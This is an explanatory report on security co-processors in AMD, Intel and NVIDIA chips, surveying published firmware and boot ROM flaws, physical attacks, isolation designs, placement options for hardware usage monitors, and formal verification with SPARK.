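AMD fixed both flaws in firmware. It began sending the fixes to computer makers in May 2026 and published its bulletin on 11 August. In the Ryzen AI 300 laptop processors, two security processors on the same chip had inherited the same mistake, and each needed its own fix. The fix for the firmware TPM was ready in late May or early June, and a version that also covered Pluton followed in August. Most of the affected products are desktop, laptop and embedded processors. Outside the embedded range, the only server processors on AMD's list are the small EPYC 4004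 and 4005 series.

The Secure Processor has also had flaws outside the TPM code. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed a buffer overflow in its bootloader, the program that loads its main firmware, after audits of desktop and laptop chips. In a May bulletin on server processors, AMD (2026) described a missing hardware lock on certain control registers. A server administrator could exploit it to reach the chip's internal management network and potentially run code in the Secure Processor. This matters to GPU customers because the Secure Processor helps to isolate confidential virtual machines on AMD servers. Even if the GPU's own co-processors work correctly, the administrator may be able to access the virtual machine that holds their session keys.

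### Boot ROM flaws that no update can remove

The first code in a secure boot has to be unchangeable, because nothing runs before it that could check a new version. This means that mistakes in it can't be fixed. The best-known example is NVIDIA's Tegra X1, a chip combining a main processor and a GPU, which Nintendo used in the Switch games console.

On 24 April 2018, researchers disclosed a buffer overflow in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra line, in the recovery mode that manufacturers use to load software over USB. According to NVIDIA's description in NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), the flaw affects some models released before 2016. An attacker who has physical access to the USB connection and can restart the device in recovery mode can run unverified code. Temkin's report on the flaw, *Vulnerability Disclosure*, explains that this code starts before the chip has locked its secrets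 away, so the attacker defeats the whole root of trust and can read the secrets in the chip's fuses.

NVIDIA could make small corrections to the boot ROM at the factory by storing patches in fuses. The manufacturer then burns one more fuse, which permanently blocks access to the patches. New chips could include a correction, but consoles already sold could not receive one. Temkin nonetheless defended the design in comments that Kotaku Australia published, arguing that if the boot ROM accepted patches after sale, anyone with a sufficiently powerful exploit could install their own and bypass every later check.

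The Switch also contained a more specialised processor, the Tegra X1's security engine, TSEC. It belongs to NVIDIA's Falcon family of small processors, which ran highly privileged firmware on Ampere and earlier GPUs. After attackers defeated the boot ROM, Nintendo made TSEC part of the console's start-up to protect new keys, but that protection also failed. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes a chain of attacks that ran code in TSEC's high-security mode. The researchers studied the console's software first, but they also had to analyse the trusted start-up code in ROM before they could defeat the hardware root of trust.

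CCC's *Breaking the black-box security coprocessor in the Nintendo Switch*, a talk at a German hacker conference, also covered running arbitrary code at TSEC's highest security level. Vulners' *Arbitrary code execution in TSEC Heavy Secure* summarises a report to Nintendo that included a flaw in TSEC's secure ROM and the recovery of secret keys. TSEC was a small, closed processor with a narrow job, and adding it to the start-up process delayed the attackers but did not stop them. It is the closest known relative of the security engines in NVIDIA's older GPUs, though those GPUs ran different firmware.

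#### Intel's CVE-2019-0090

Intel's best-known permanent flaw is in the CSME's access controller, which limits which other parts of the chipset may read or write the CSME's memory. On affected chips, the controller is off by default after a reset, and the boot ROM turns it on a few hundred microseconds later. During that interval, another component could access the CSME's memory while the CSME was running its most trusted code.

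Intel gave the flaw a severity score of 7.1 and said that exploiting it requires physical access. Positive Technologies argued in *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* that some attackers might exploit it remotely, for example on machines whose maker allows remote updates of other chipset firmware. Intel noted in a later white paper that Positive Technologies' researchers had tested a computer whose manufacturer had not completed the final locking step. The test therefore proves that the flaw is real, but not that the same method works on every finished computer. In an April 2020 post, Intel said it knew of no real attacks that had used the flaw.

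A successful attack would nonetheless be very serious. The attacker could compromise in some way all ten functions that Intel (2020) listed as dependent on the CSME, including checking the main processor's boot firmware, running the integrated TPM and controlling debug access. The attacker could also load their own CSME firmware and take the chip's attestation keys.

The loss of one particular secret, the *chipset key*, explains why an attack could outlast later updates. Intel gives each chip a random 256-bit chipset key. At start-up, the boot ROM uses a standard cryptographic function, HMAC-SHA256, to derive the other keys from it:

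*derived key* = HMAC-SHA256(*chipset key*; *label*, *firmware security version*)

Each derived key depends on the chipset key, a label for the key's purpose, and a firmware version number. Intel raises the version number when it releases an important security fix, which gives the new firmware keys that the old firmware never had. If somebody exploits an ordinary firmware flaw to steal a derived key, Intel can retire that key by raising the version number. But somebody who has the chipset key and knows the labels can calculate the derived keys for every version, including future ones. The key that a machine uses to request a replacement attestation key from Intel's servers also comes from the chipset key, so the normal recovery process depends on the stolen secret.

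Positive Technologies wrote that no firmware update could fix the flaw, while Intel wrote that updates could prevent the known attacks. Both can be true, because an update cannot change the ROM or the hardware default but can block some of the routes that other components use to send requests to the CSME. On one chipset family, for example, the new firmware sets the chipset's internal network to block these requests before each reset, and lifts the block once the access controller is on. This works only if the separate power management firmware also works correctly, so the repair adds another component to the trusted computing base. Intel later had to close another route, through a debugging connection, on some other chips.

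A person with physical access might also defeat the workaround by replacing the new firmware with an old version that still has the 2017 flaws. Some chips can refuse old versions in hardware, but Intel listed four of the eight affected chipset families as lacking this ability. On machines with those chipsets, an attacker could use the 2017 flaws to reach a permanent flaw that the workaround had blocked.

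#### Why the remedy is new silicon

Only later chips fully fix CVE-2019-0090, because their access controller is on from the start. Intel named nine newer platforms with this change, and Positive Technologies advised concerned owners to consider moving to tenth-generation or later processors. NVIDIA could likewise fix the Tegra flaw only in units that had not left the factory.

Sometimes a manufacturer can prevent faulty code from running without changing it. Cisco, which used the Tegra X1 in some products, issued an update that permanently disables recovery mode (Cisco, 2018). This worked because Cisco's customers could do without that mode and the update reached the devices before an attacker did. This approach would not help if the flaw were in code that runs at every start, such as the signature check.

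*Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices by the US research organisation MITRE, says that owners may have to retire and replace affected devices. On a games console, such a flaw mostly leads to unauthorised software. An operator with thousands of accelerators could have to choose between replacing the fleet and no longer offering the guarantees that customers pay for. Finding mistakes before manufacture therefore matters most in the co-processor's boot ROM.

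### Physical attacks

*Fault injection* means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or surroundings to cause an error an attacker can exploit. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin briefly disturbed the supply voltage of the AMD Secure Processor in EPYC server processors during start-up, which made it accept firmware that AMD had not signed. The attack worked on every generation that then supported AMD's encrypted virtual machines (Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3).

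The attacker needed to open the server, attach equipment to its circuit board and restart the machine repeatedly. They could then load their own firmware, decrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine and extract the keys the chip uses to prove its identity. On the newest chips, AMD derived the attestation key from both a chip secret and the firmware version, much as Intel did with the CSME, but the researchers recovered enough to calculate valid keys for any version. A firmware update cannot prevent such an attack because the fault occurs in the boot ROM's check, before any replaceable firmware runs.

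An attacker can use the stolen keys away from the chip they came from. Suppose a dishonest cloud administrator buys an EPYC processor, extracts its keys in a private laboratory and uses them to sign reports about a different server. A customer who requests attestation receives a report signed with a genuine AMD key and sends their data, which the server does not protect. Giving each chip its own keys does not prevent this, because most customers will accept any genuine chip of the right model. The vendor can revoke a key, but only after learning that it has been stolen. Positive Technologies pointed out that the theft of an Intel chipset key leaves no trace.

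In the 2025 project TEE.fail, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The device recorded the encrypted data passing through without disturbing the hardware. Intel's and AMD's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, and the researchers could work out secret keys from these repetitions. The attacker needed to install the device inside the server and control its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000, so access and skill were greater barriers than money.

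The secrets recovered in TEE.fail included keys for Intel's attestation. The program that held those keys ran in a protected area of the main processor, so the attack did not break into a security co-processor, but it still affected GPUs. The researchers could use the stolen keys to pass off an unprotected virtual machine as a protected one, and so defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing without extracting a key from the GPU. The device used in the attack would be much harder to fit between a data-centre GPU and its memory, because they share one package, but an attacker doesn't need to do that if attacking the processor next to the GPU is enough.

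AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all exclude such attacks from the threats they promise to withstand. Cloud customers can reduce the risk by choosing a provider that controls who enters its data centers.

### Security processors and management controllers

Reports of hacked AI servers often concern the *baseboard management controller* (BMC) rather than a security processor. The BMC is a small computer on the server's circuit board that lets administrators turn the server on, watch its temperature and install firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. Servers with NVIDIA's HGX board, which carries eight GPUs, have another management controller on that board.

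CVE-2024-0114, which NVIDIA scored 8.1, was a flaw in the HGX management controller of the Hopper generation. An attacker who already had administrator access to the server's BMC could use it to gain administrator access to the HGX controller too, and might then run code, tamper with data or interrupt the service. NVIDIA describes the flaw as being in the management controller, which is outside the GPUs and therefore outside the FSP, GSP and SEC2. An attacker who took over the controller would be in a good position to send the GPUs harmful commands or firmware, but the FSP would still reject firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature. The attacker would also need another flaw to get the GPU's keys.

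Intel's Management Engine protects attestation keys and also runs Active Management Technology, which lets a company's technicians control office computers over the network. The one 2017 flaw exploitable over a network was in this remote management software, as were four of the 13 flaws in the 2019 bulletin. NVIDIA keeps remote management on a separate controller, so outside input has fewer ways to reach the security processor. That controller still needs protection because it can disrupt every GPU it manages.

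### What the number of known flaws can reveal

The number of published flaws is not a reliable way to rank these products, because it depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose that one processor has 20 flaws and its maker's testers find 60 per cent of them, while another has 60 flaws and outsiders find 5 per cent. The public list would show 12 flaws for the first and three for the second, although the second would have more than seven times as many still undiscovered. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of the flaws has been found in any of the products here.

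Deliberate searches uncovered many of the recorded flaws. NVIDIA's own team found the DGX Spark flaws, and Intel credited its employees with 11 of the 13 flaws in its 2019 bulletin. Intel researchers also reported the two TPM flaws of 2026 that AMD then had to fix. Outsiders have chosen targets based on their goals, the cost of the hardware and their access to it. Switch owners wanted to run their own software, and a console costs far less than a data-centre GPU. Researchers have also had years of access to phone chips such as Google's Titan M, and Google has reviewed AMD's Secure Processor with AMD's cooperation.

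The FSP, GSP and SEC2 have no comparable public record of flaws. Their firmware is closed, an H100 is expensive, and many users only rent one from a cloud company that would not let them attach equipment to the board. The shortage of published flaws is therefore weak evidence that these processors are sound. The evidence against them is also indirect, since most of it comes from CPUs, phones and consoles, whose makers faced different attackers and often worked with older designs.

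The older cases still help predict which kinds of failure to expect. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are experienced companies that designed these processors specifically for security, yet all three shipped memory errors in them. Intel and NVIDIA also shipped mistakes they could fix only in later chips. Anyone designing a new co-processor with the same methods would need a good reason to expect better results.

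## Keeping the processor small and its access narrow

Designers try to remove functions the co-processor can do without, since each one could contain bugs, and to close interfaces through which outsiders can reach it. They also try to limit each remaining part to the access its job requires, so that a part with no need for the keys cannot leak them.

Dividing the firmware can help even when none of it can be removed. Some processors based on RISC-V, an instruction set that any company can implement and extend, use a program called a security monitor to keep protected programs apart. The monitor often runs at the same privilege level as much larger firmware, so a flaw in that firmware can expose the monitor. *Dorami* (Kuhne, Volos and Shinde, 2025) isolates the monitor from the rest of the firmware using features RISC-V processors already have, and reports no large overheads.

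The earlier model of program size, which gave 60,000 lines of firmware a 45% chance of an exploitable flaw, also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of splitting the firmware. Suppose a designer moves the keys and the code that protects them into a separate part of 5,000 lines. To reach the keys, an attacker who enters through the other 55,000 lines now needs a flaw there (42%) and another in the small part (5%). If flaws occur independently, the chance that both exist is 0.42 × 0.05, or about 2%. This estimate assumes that the two parts are fully separate. An attacker who wants data that the larger part handles still needs only one flaw.

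### From Ampere's boot chain to Hopper's

NVIDIA considerably simplified its GPUs' start-up between the Ampere and Hopper generations. In both, the aim is to get the GSP running its main firmware, GSP-RM, after checking every program along the way.

Ampere's control processors are Falcons, which run code at three levels of trust. The processor's own hardware checks the most trusted kind, called "heavy secure" code. Only heavy secure code can normally load programs of the two lower levels onto other Falcons. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an Ampere GPU starts roughly as follows:

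1. After a reset, a heavy secure program called FWSEC runs on the GSP and loads initialisation code onto another Falcon, the PMU.
2. A further FWSEC command, also on the GSP, sets up a write-protected region of memory. Neither the host nor less trusted firmware may do this.
3. The driver loads another heavy secure program, Booter, onto SEC2, whose boot ROM checks its signature.
4. Booter checks GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP at the middle level of trust.
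5. SEC2 now needs its own working firmware, but neither the host nor GSP-RM has enough privilege to load it. The GSP therefore switches temporarily to a heavy secure program, which loads SEC2's firmware, and then goes back to running GSP-RM.

The host's driver has to extract some of the programs from the firmware stored on the card, set control registers on SEC2 and the GSP, and start each stage in the right order.

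On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver waits until the FSP is ready and sends it one message containing a pointer to the next program and that program's signature. The FSP checks the program and starts it. The program, which Gu and colleagues call the GSP's first mutable code, then checks and launches GSP-RM. The FSP reports success or an error to the driver.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, this sequence no longer includes SEC2, Booter or the separate FWSEC stage. The root of trust for GSP-RM is now the FSP's boot ROM instead of SEC2's. The boot message carries the position and size of the memory region that FWSEC used to prepare, so the driver no longer runs a separate program to prepare it.

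The change removes several opportunities for an attacker who controls the host. On Ampere, the host could load several programs with nearly unlimited access, and a flaw in any of them could expose the whole chip. The host also configured the security processors directly through their registers. On Hopper, the host has to submit a request, which the FSP can check and reject. The chain also no longer starts on SEC2, which accepts work from ordinary applications.

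Fewer stages do not necessarily mean less code. GSP-RM still handles the large set of commands described earlier. The FSP also handles requests to read or change the GPU's protected settings. These requests use the same header format as the boot message, so a mistake in the code that reads the header could affect both.

SEC2 also remains in the GPU for confidential computing and may be returning to the boot process. Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP by a procedure similar to the FSP's. The Linux documentation describes only the FSP procedure. If Blackwell GPUs support both, NVIDIA has to secure both, which would undo part of the simplification.

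### Peregrine and its three barriers

NVIDIA was also replacing the Falcons with RISC-V cores, a move it began in 2016, according to Adam Zabrocki (2025) in *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?*, a talk he gave with his NVIDIA colleague Marko Mitic at the DEF CON security conference. Each chipset now has 10 to 40 of these cores, and total shipments of them passed one billion in 2024.

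The cores are part of a subsystem called Peregrine, which combines a RISC-V core with security hardware and a direct memory access (DMA) engine, which copies data without passing it through the core. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), an account of a keynote by NVIDIA's Frans Sijstermans, reports that more than 30 control and management jobs use Peregrine. The GSP's job is one of them. All of these jobs share one software stack, including the boot code and the operating system.

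Sharing the stack lets NVIDIA concentrate its security work on one set of programs, but a single mistake could then appear in dozens of functions across the product range. NVIDIA therefore needs barriers that limit what an attacker gains from any one flaw.

The *separation kernel* is a small program that splits one processor into partitions that cannot interfere with each other. EDACafe (2024) likens it to a minimal hypervisor inside a single core. When several virtual machines share a GPU, each has its own partition on the GSP. Engineers can check each partition separately. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a blog report on the Black Hat version of the talk, adds that each partition has its own signed configuration and that NVIDIA wrote the kernel in a language that supports mathematical proof.

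With *pointer masking*, the processor ignores the top bits of a pointer (a value that holds a memory address) when it looks up the address. Software can use those bits for a short tag and give each block of memory a tag as well. Masking only makes room for the pointer's tag. A separate check has to compare the two tags, and it can catch a pointer that strays into another block. Zabrocki's talk includes such checks among the defences NVIDIA is using to prepare for future threats, so some shipped cores may not have them.

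*Input/output physical memory protection* (IOPMP) is a hardware filter on memory requests. It is necessary because a processor's usual memory protection sits inside the core, and a DMA engine's requests don't pass through the core. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program barred from reading a block of memory could otherwise have the DMA engine copy it. With IOPMP, each request carries a number identifying the hardware that sent it. The filter looks up the address ranges and types of access permitted for that number and blocks any request that does not match.

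The filter has to be fast because memory requests wait for it. In *IOPMP Proposal*, NVIDIA engineers joxie and andym rejected an early version that searched many entries for each request and stored a list of permitted requesters in every entry. Their revised design uses the requester's number to select a short range of entries and searches only those.

IOPMP depends on correctly identifying the source of each request, which its specification leaves to the chip's designer. Cunha and colleagues describe an NXP automotive chip on which all the cores in a cluster share one identifier, so no filter can give them different permissions. An IOPMP identifier refers to a piece of hardware, not the program using it. If two partitions take turns on one core and use the same DMA engine, the designer has to give their requests different identifiers or have the kernel change the filter's entries at each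 switch.

The filter's settings need protection too. On some Arm chips, the trusted operating system can reprogram the memory filter while the chip is running, so an attacker who takes over that system can lift the restrictions.

Zabrocki's summary describes IOPMP as ratified, but Cunha and colleagues still treated it as a proposal in February 2026. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* also has no separate entry for it, so outside reviewers cannot assume that NVIDIA's filter follows a settled public standard.

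### One compromised partition

In a hypothetical layout, a Peregrine core has three partitions. One reads messages from the host, another holds the key that signs attestation reports, and the third controls the GPU's memory settings. The message partition has a common flaw. It doesn't check the length of a message, and a malicious tenant sends one too long for the buffer.

If the core compares tags, it may stop the attack as soon as the write reaches a block with a different tag. With random eight-bit tags, one stray pointer in 256 would still match by chance. Suppose the attack succeeds and the tenant can run code in the message partition.

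| The attacker's next step | Barrier | How the barrier could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read the signing key directly | Separation kernel | A flaw in the kernel |
| Have the DMA engine copy the key | IOPMP | Wrong entries, or partitions that share a number |
| Give the partition more memory | Signed configuration | A flaw in the code that applies it |
| Ask the signing partition to sign a false report | None of the three | The signing partition has to check the request itself |
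| Read or alter messages from the host | None | The partition needs this access for its job |

In the last two rows, the attacker uses access that the partition is supposed to have. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing fewer kinds of message between partitions. For example, the signing partition could take its firmware measurements directly from the boot process instead of from the message partition. The message partition could then request a report but not choose its contents.

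The barriers would protect much less if the flaw were in the partition that controls memory. As RISC-V International explains, the GSP translates the driver's requests into settings for the hardware. Some of its code must therefore have access to the memory controllers' settings, and an attacker who takes over that code can change them too. The separation kernel can only keep other partitions from having this access.

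Some research designs isolate components further. In *A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration*, Pauls, Haas and Verma describe a chip made of separate tiles. Hardware on each tile blocks communication with other tiles unless the operating system opens a channel. In their voice assistant example, one accelerator turns speech into text and another works out what the user wants. The second never receives the audio, so an attacker who takes it over cannot record the user.

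The enforcing hardware took up 7.7% of the area of the prototype's accelerator tile. That is a small share, but the accelerator performs only 32 billion operations a second. An H100 can perform about 60,000 times as many, so the figure is a poor guide to how much area similar isolation would need in a data-centre GPU.

### Where to put the processor

A co-processor's location affects what it can observe and how easily someone can tamper with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares locations for a *guarantee processor*, a proposed auditable co-processor that would check, and could enforce, rules about how an accelerator is used. Many of the same considerations apply to any security co-processor. The table combines that analysis with points from O'Gara and colleagues. The entries for the chiplet, a separate piece of silicon inside the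 accelerator's package, are partly inference.

| Location | Physical exposure | Reach into the chip | Ease of audit | Shared resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main die | Lowest | Widest | Hard, unless its block is separate and open | Possibly caches and memory |
| Chiplet | Low, but its links cross the package | Wide, if connected to the data path | Easier, because the design is separate | Package and power supply |
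| Board | High | Narrow, mainly power use and any memory the GPU lets it read | Easiest with a dedicated part | Board connections |
| Network card | High | Traffic between servers and any memory the GPU lets it read | Moderate | Network hardware that also carries ordinary traffic |

If the co-processor is on the main die, an attacker would need advanced equipment to reach the signals between it and the rest of the chip. Diverting chips before the co-processor was added would also be hard, because the factory makes both together. The drawbacks are delay and secrecy. Outsiders cannot easily inspect a component built into a proprietary design, although a manufacturer could keep it in a separate block and publish only that block's design.

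Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that replacing older chips in frontier AI development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A main-die design would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. They wanted deployment by 2027, which is now too soon for any main-die design that manufacturers haven't started.

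A chiplet can have its own published design and still sit close to the accelerator's data. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might take a package apart and reassemble it with different components. They suggest pairing the parts so that each checks the others' identity and refuses to work with a substitute.

A processor on the board is the easiest kind to add to existing machines and also the easiest to remove. It might read the GPU's memory over the link to the host, but the data would pass through several other components, and a skilled attacker might falsify it. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks direct memory access by other companies' devices. A board-level monitor would therefore need NVIDIA's help, or customers would have to give up the protection they want from confidential mode.

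The network card is in a better position because traffic between servers has to pass through it. Amazon already uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between virtual machines. But data on the faster links between GPUs in the same server or rack does not pass through the network card, so the card would miss a workload small enough to run within that server or rack.

Sharing hardware is most concerning when the co-processor is on the main die. If it uses the same cache as untrusted programs, those programs may learn something about its secrets by timing their own memory accesses. O'Gara and colleagues suggest researching designs that share no such resources. They also consider placing trusted execution outside the AI chip, as Intel does with its Management Engine, which would create a clear boundary without affecting the accelerator's speed.

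### Signing reports and inspecting workloads

The discrete cryptographic module described earlier can stay small and needs little access to the rest of the chip, but a processor that inspects workloads needs much more computing power and access. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to run general-purpose programs, see the accelerator's data, keep accurate time and accept authorised updates. They think existing components, including the processors in TPMs, could meet a minimal version of these requirements.

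Their fuller version is far more demanding. They would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, to check that the chip's reports are accurate. That takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Even on the older H100, 1/192 of peak speed would be about 10 trillion operations a second, which calls for a small accelerator rather than a key store.

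Encrypting the data that passes through the guarantee processor would add to the load. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost as a share of an H100's computing power:

*share* = *bytes per second* × *operations per byte* ÷ *the chip's operations per second*

If encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and the chip performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, encrypting all traffic to the GPU's memory, at 3,000 gigabytes a second, would take about 11% of the chip's computing capacity. Encrypting the links between GPUs, at 900 gigabytes a second, would take about 3%, and encrypting the connection to the host and the wider network, at 128 gigabytes a second, would take about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could lower these figures, but the closer a security processor sits to the accelerator's core, the more data it has to handle.

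Whether an inspector needs this much power and access depends on what it has to report. A simple signing module could be enough to report how many operations a chip has performed if it were combined with counters that the user cannot reset, which O'Gara and colleagues call secure meters. The signing module would never have access to the model or its data. But a count cannot show whether those operations trained a model or served customers, and O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the chip's state a processor must read to classify workloads reliably. The processor might need only performance counters, or it might have to read the application's memory.

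For cases that require inspection, Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting the guarantee processor's work. It could read from a simple buffer on the data path and control a separate encryption engine, while other hardware handled the high-speed traffic. Because all data entering and leaving the accelerator would pass through the buffer, the processor would not need to trust the accelerator's internal workings. Its code could stay smaller, though it would still see the customer's data.

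A designer could also keep the signing key in a module separate from the inspector. An attacker who took over the inspector might still get false findings signed until the vendor fixed the flaw, but could not copy the key and keep forging reports afterward.

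## Proving the hardware and firmware correct

A small, separate part is also easier to prove correct. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a design or program meets a stated specification. Tests can cover only a sample of inputs, because a 32-byte message, for example, has 2^256 possible values, more than any computer could try. A proof can cover all of them by representing the message as an unknown.

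Every correctness proof compares a detailed description of a system with a simpler one that people can read and judge. Engineers can do this at several layers of a security co-processor. At the lowest layer, the simpler description is the *instruction set*, which defines each instruction the processor must carry out and its exact effect.

| Layer | Detailed description | Simpler description | What the proof takes for granted |
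|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | The circuit | The instruction set | The instruction set itself is safe |
| Firmware | The source code | Contracts that the programmers write | The compiler and the processor work correctly |
| Whole device | The circuit with its firmware | A short account of permitted commands and replies | Nobody disturbs the hardware physically |

### A contract for one routine

A routine that copies a message from the host into a fixed buffer is a good example, because a missing length check there is one of the most common firmware flaws. The contract below is in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed so that programs can be proved correct. (It is unrelated to NVIDIA's DGX Spark computer.) The buffer has 256 bytes, numbered 0 to 255.

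```
procedure Copy_Message
  (Message : in Byte_Array;
   Length  : in Natural;
   Buffer  : in out Byte_Buffer)
with
  Pre  => Message'First = 0
          and Length <= Message'Length
          and Length <= 256,
  Post => (for all I in 0 .. 255 =>
             Buffer (I) = (if I < Length then Message (I) else 0));
```

The line beginning "Pre" is the *precondition*. The calling code must ensure that the length does not exceed the size of the message or of the buffer. The *postcondition*, "Post", requires the routine to deliver a buffer holding the message, followed by zeros.

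Suppose the routine copies one byte at a time. The prover has to show that every write lands inside the buffer. Whenever the routine writes to position *I*, *I* < *Length*. The precondition gives *Length* ≤ 256, so *I* is at most 255. A similar argument covers reading from the message.

To prove the postcondition, the programmer usually adds a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant would be that positions 0 to *I* of the buffer match the same positions of the message. The prover shows that the first pass makes this true and that each later pass keeps it true. It then does the same for the zeros.

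The prover also checks every call to the routine. If the length came from the host, the prover can establish only that it is not negative, not that it is at most 256, so it reports a failure. For the proof to succeed, the programmer must add a test that rejects longer messages, which would otherwise overflow the buffer.

Programmers can leave out the postcondition and still prove the *absence of run-time errors*, such as writing outside a buffer, dividing by zero or producing a number too large for its type. A stronger result, *full functional correctness*, means that the program does everything its specification requires. A version of the routine that copied nothing, or one that left the end of an earlier customer's message in the buffer, would still have no run-time errors.

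SPARK users distinguish five levels of assurance, from Stone to Platinum. Silver means the code is proved free of run-time errors, Gold adds proofs of selected important properties, and Platinum means proof of full functional correctness. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, engineers run the prover with the same settings for Silver and Gold, and only the properties they try to prove differ. A buyer of "formally verified" firmware therefore needs to ask which properties the vendor proved.

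### SPARK at NVIDIA

NVIDIA turned to SPARK because it could not tell when it had tested its C code enough. Daniel Rohrer, its vice president of software security, calls testing security "pretty much impossible" in *NVIDIA*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. In the last quarter of 2018, a small NVIDIA team tried the language on two existing programs. One was a root of trust for the code on several other security processors, and the other changed the size of protected memory regions. Within three months, the team had converted nearly all of both programs from C to SPARK.

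NVIDIA started using SPARK in selected firmware in 2019. It had five developers trained in the language at the end of 2018 and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022. By then, according to the case study, NVIDIA had used SPARK for checks on the GPU's firmware image, portions of boot ROMs, secure monitor firmware, and parts of an isolation kernel for an embedded operating system. That kernel appears to be the separation kernel on NVIDIA's RISC-V cores. This effort is especially worthwhile for the boot ROM because mistakes there can't be fixed after the chip is made.

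Most of this work aimed to prove the absence of run-time errors. James Xu, a senior manager for GPU software security, gave that guarantee as the main reason for using SPARK. Cameron Buschardt, who was responsible for the embedded operating system's architecture, also sought to prove that critical portions of the code behaved exactly like a model of them. AdaCore mentions "portions" of boot ROMs and "components" of the kernel, so the case study does not show that NVIDIA has proved either completely.

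The case study gives no figures for money spent or hours worked. Xu had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but found the delay "a minor annoyance" when teams chose small, well-isolated pieces of code. Buschardt described his first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms as "disastrous". He later compared new SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C and found almost identical machine code and no loss of speed. One reason was that his team had proved all its properties, so it could leave out the run-time checks that SPARK programs otherwise make. Leaving them out saves time, but no run-time check can then catch the error if an assumption behind the proof is false.

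AdaCore selected these statements for publication, and some are broader than the evidence behind them. Xu said that about 70% of common published vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK and that an outside auditor who asks about such errors need not read the code. The 70% figure describes the language rather than NVIDIA's own record. An auditor would still have to read the code, or at least its contracts, to find logic errors.

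NVIDIA's engineers have made narrower claims in their own talks. The programme describes Marko Mitic, who gave the 2025 DEF CON talk with Zabrocki, as leading the adoption of SPARK in NVIDIA's "most critical software components". In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Mitic explains that when SPARK code calls a C routine, SPARK proves that the call satisfies the routine's precondition. Engineers have to test the postcondition, because the C code guarantees nothing. If Copy_Message called a C routine to do the copying, for example, the prover could show that the length was safe, but not that the C code stopped writing at that length.

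NVIDIA and AdaCore have also published a process for developing SPARK software for vehicles. They warn that it does not represent either company's current internal practice, so it is only indirect evidence about GPU firmware. The process lets engineers prove one part of a software unit and test the rest. It does not cover concurrency, where several activities use the same data at once, although GPU firmware has to share memory with other hardware that runs at the same time.

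The process also shows how much the prover, GNATprove, relies on human review. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* links each of the prover's assumptions to a step that should make it true. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* adds conditions on software outside the process, such as requiring code in other languages to follow SPARK's rules for any data it shares with proved code. If a programmer breaks one of these rules, GNATprove may still accept a proof that no longer describes the real system.

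The DGX Spark flaws suggest that NVIDIA's use of the SPARK language has gaps. A valid proof that the code had no run-time errors would have ruled out the two out-of-bounds writes in the SROOT security processor, so the affected code either had no such proof or violated one of its assumptions. The most severe flaw, poor control of privileges, could have been present even in code with a valid proof of this kind. To rule it out, engineers would have had to specify who may access each part of the chip and prove that the firmware enforces those rules.

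### The processor's circuit against its instruction set

A proof about firmware is useful only if the processor carries out each instruction correctly. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, tested this assumption on two small open-source RISC-V cores. The first, Ibex, is maintained by the non-profit company lowRISC and is the processor in the OpenTitan root of trust. Microsoft developed the second, CHERIoT-Ibex, by adding *capabilities* to Ibex. A capability is a pointer that carries limits on the memory a program may reach with it and on what it may do there. A program can narrow these limits but must never be able to widen them.

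The researchers started from existing descriptions of the two instruction sets, written in Sail, a language for defining exactly what each instruction does. They built a tool that translates Sail into SystemVerilog, a language for describing circuits, so that a commercial checker could compare the description with the real design. They then proved that if the processor and the description start in the same state, they make the same sequence of memory reads and writes, however long they run. They also proved that the processor does not get stuck, provided the memory responds within a fixed time.

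A checker cannot simulate a processor for ever, so the researchers relied mostly on *k-induction*. Let *P*(*n*) mean that a property holds in clock cycle *n*. The checker has to establish two facts:

*P*(0), *P*(1), …, *P*(*k* − 1) are all true

for every *n*, if *P*(*n*), …, *P*(*n* + *k* − 1) are true, then *P*(*n* + *k*) is true

A proof by induction shows that a property holds in the first cycle, and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. Together these two facts imply that the property holds in every cycle. The second is harder to prove because the checker also considers states the real processor can never enter, and it may find failures there. An engineer has to study each false alarm and add an invariant that rules out the impossible states. The researchers found almost all their invariants this way, by hand.

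The verification team found about 30 bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex, which was then fairly early in development. Four of them let a program gain more access than its capability allowed. In one, a subtraction in the bounds check could wrap around from zero to a very large number, so the processor permitted accesses outside the allowed range. The designers worked with the team to fix it, which took several attempts.

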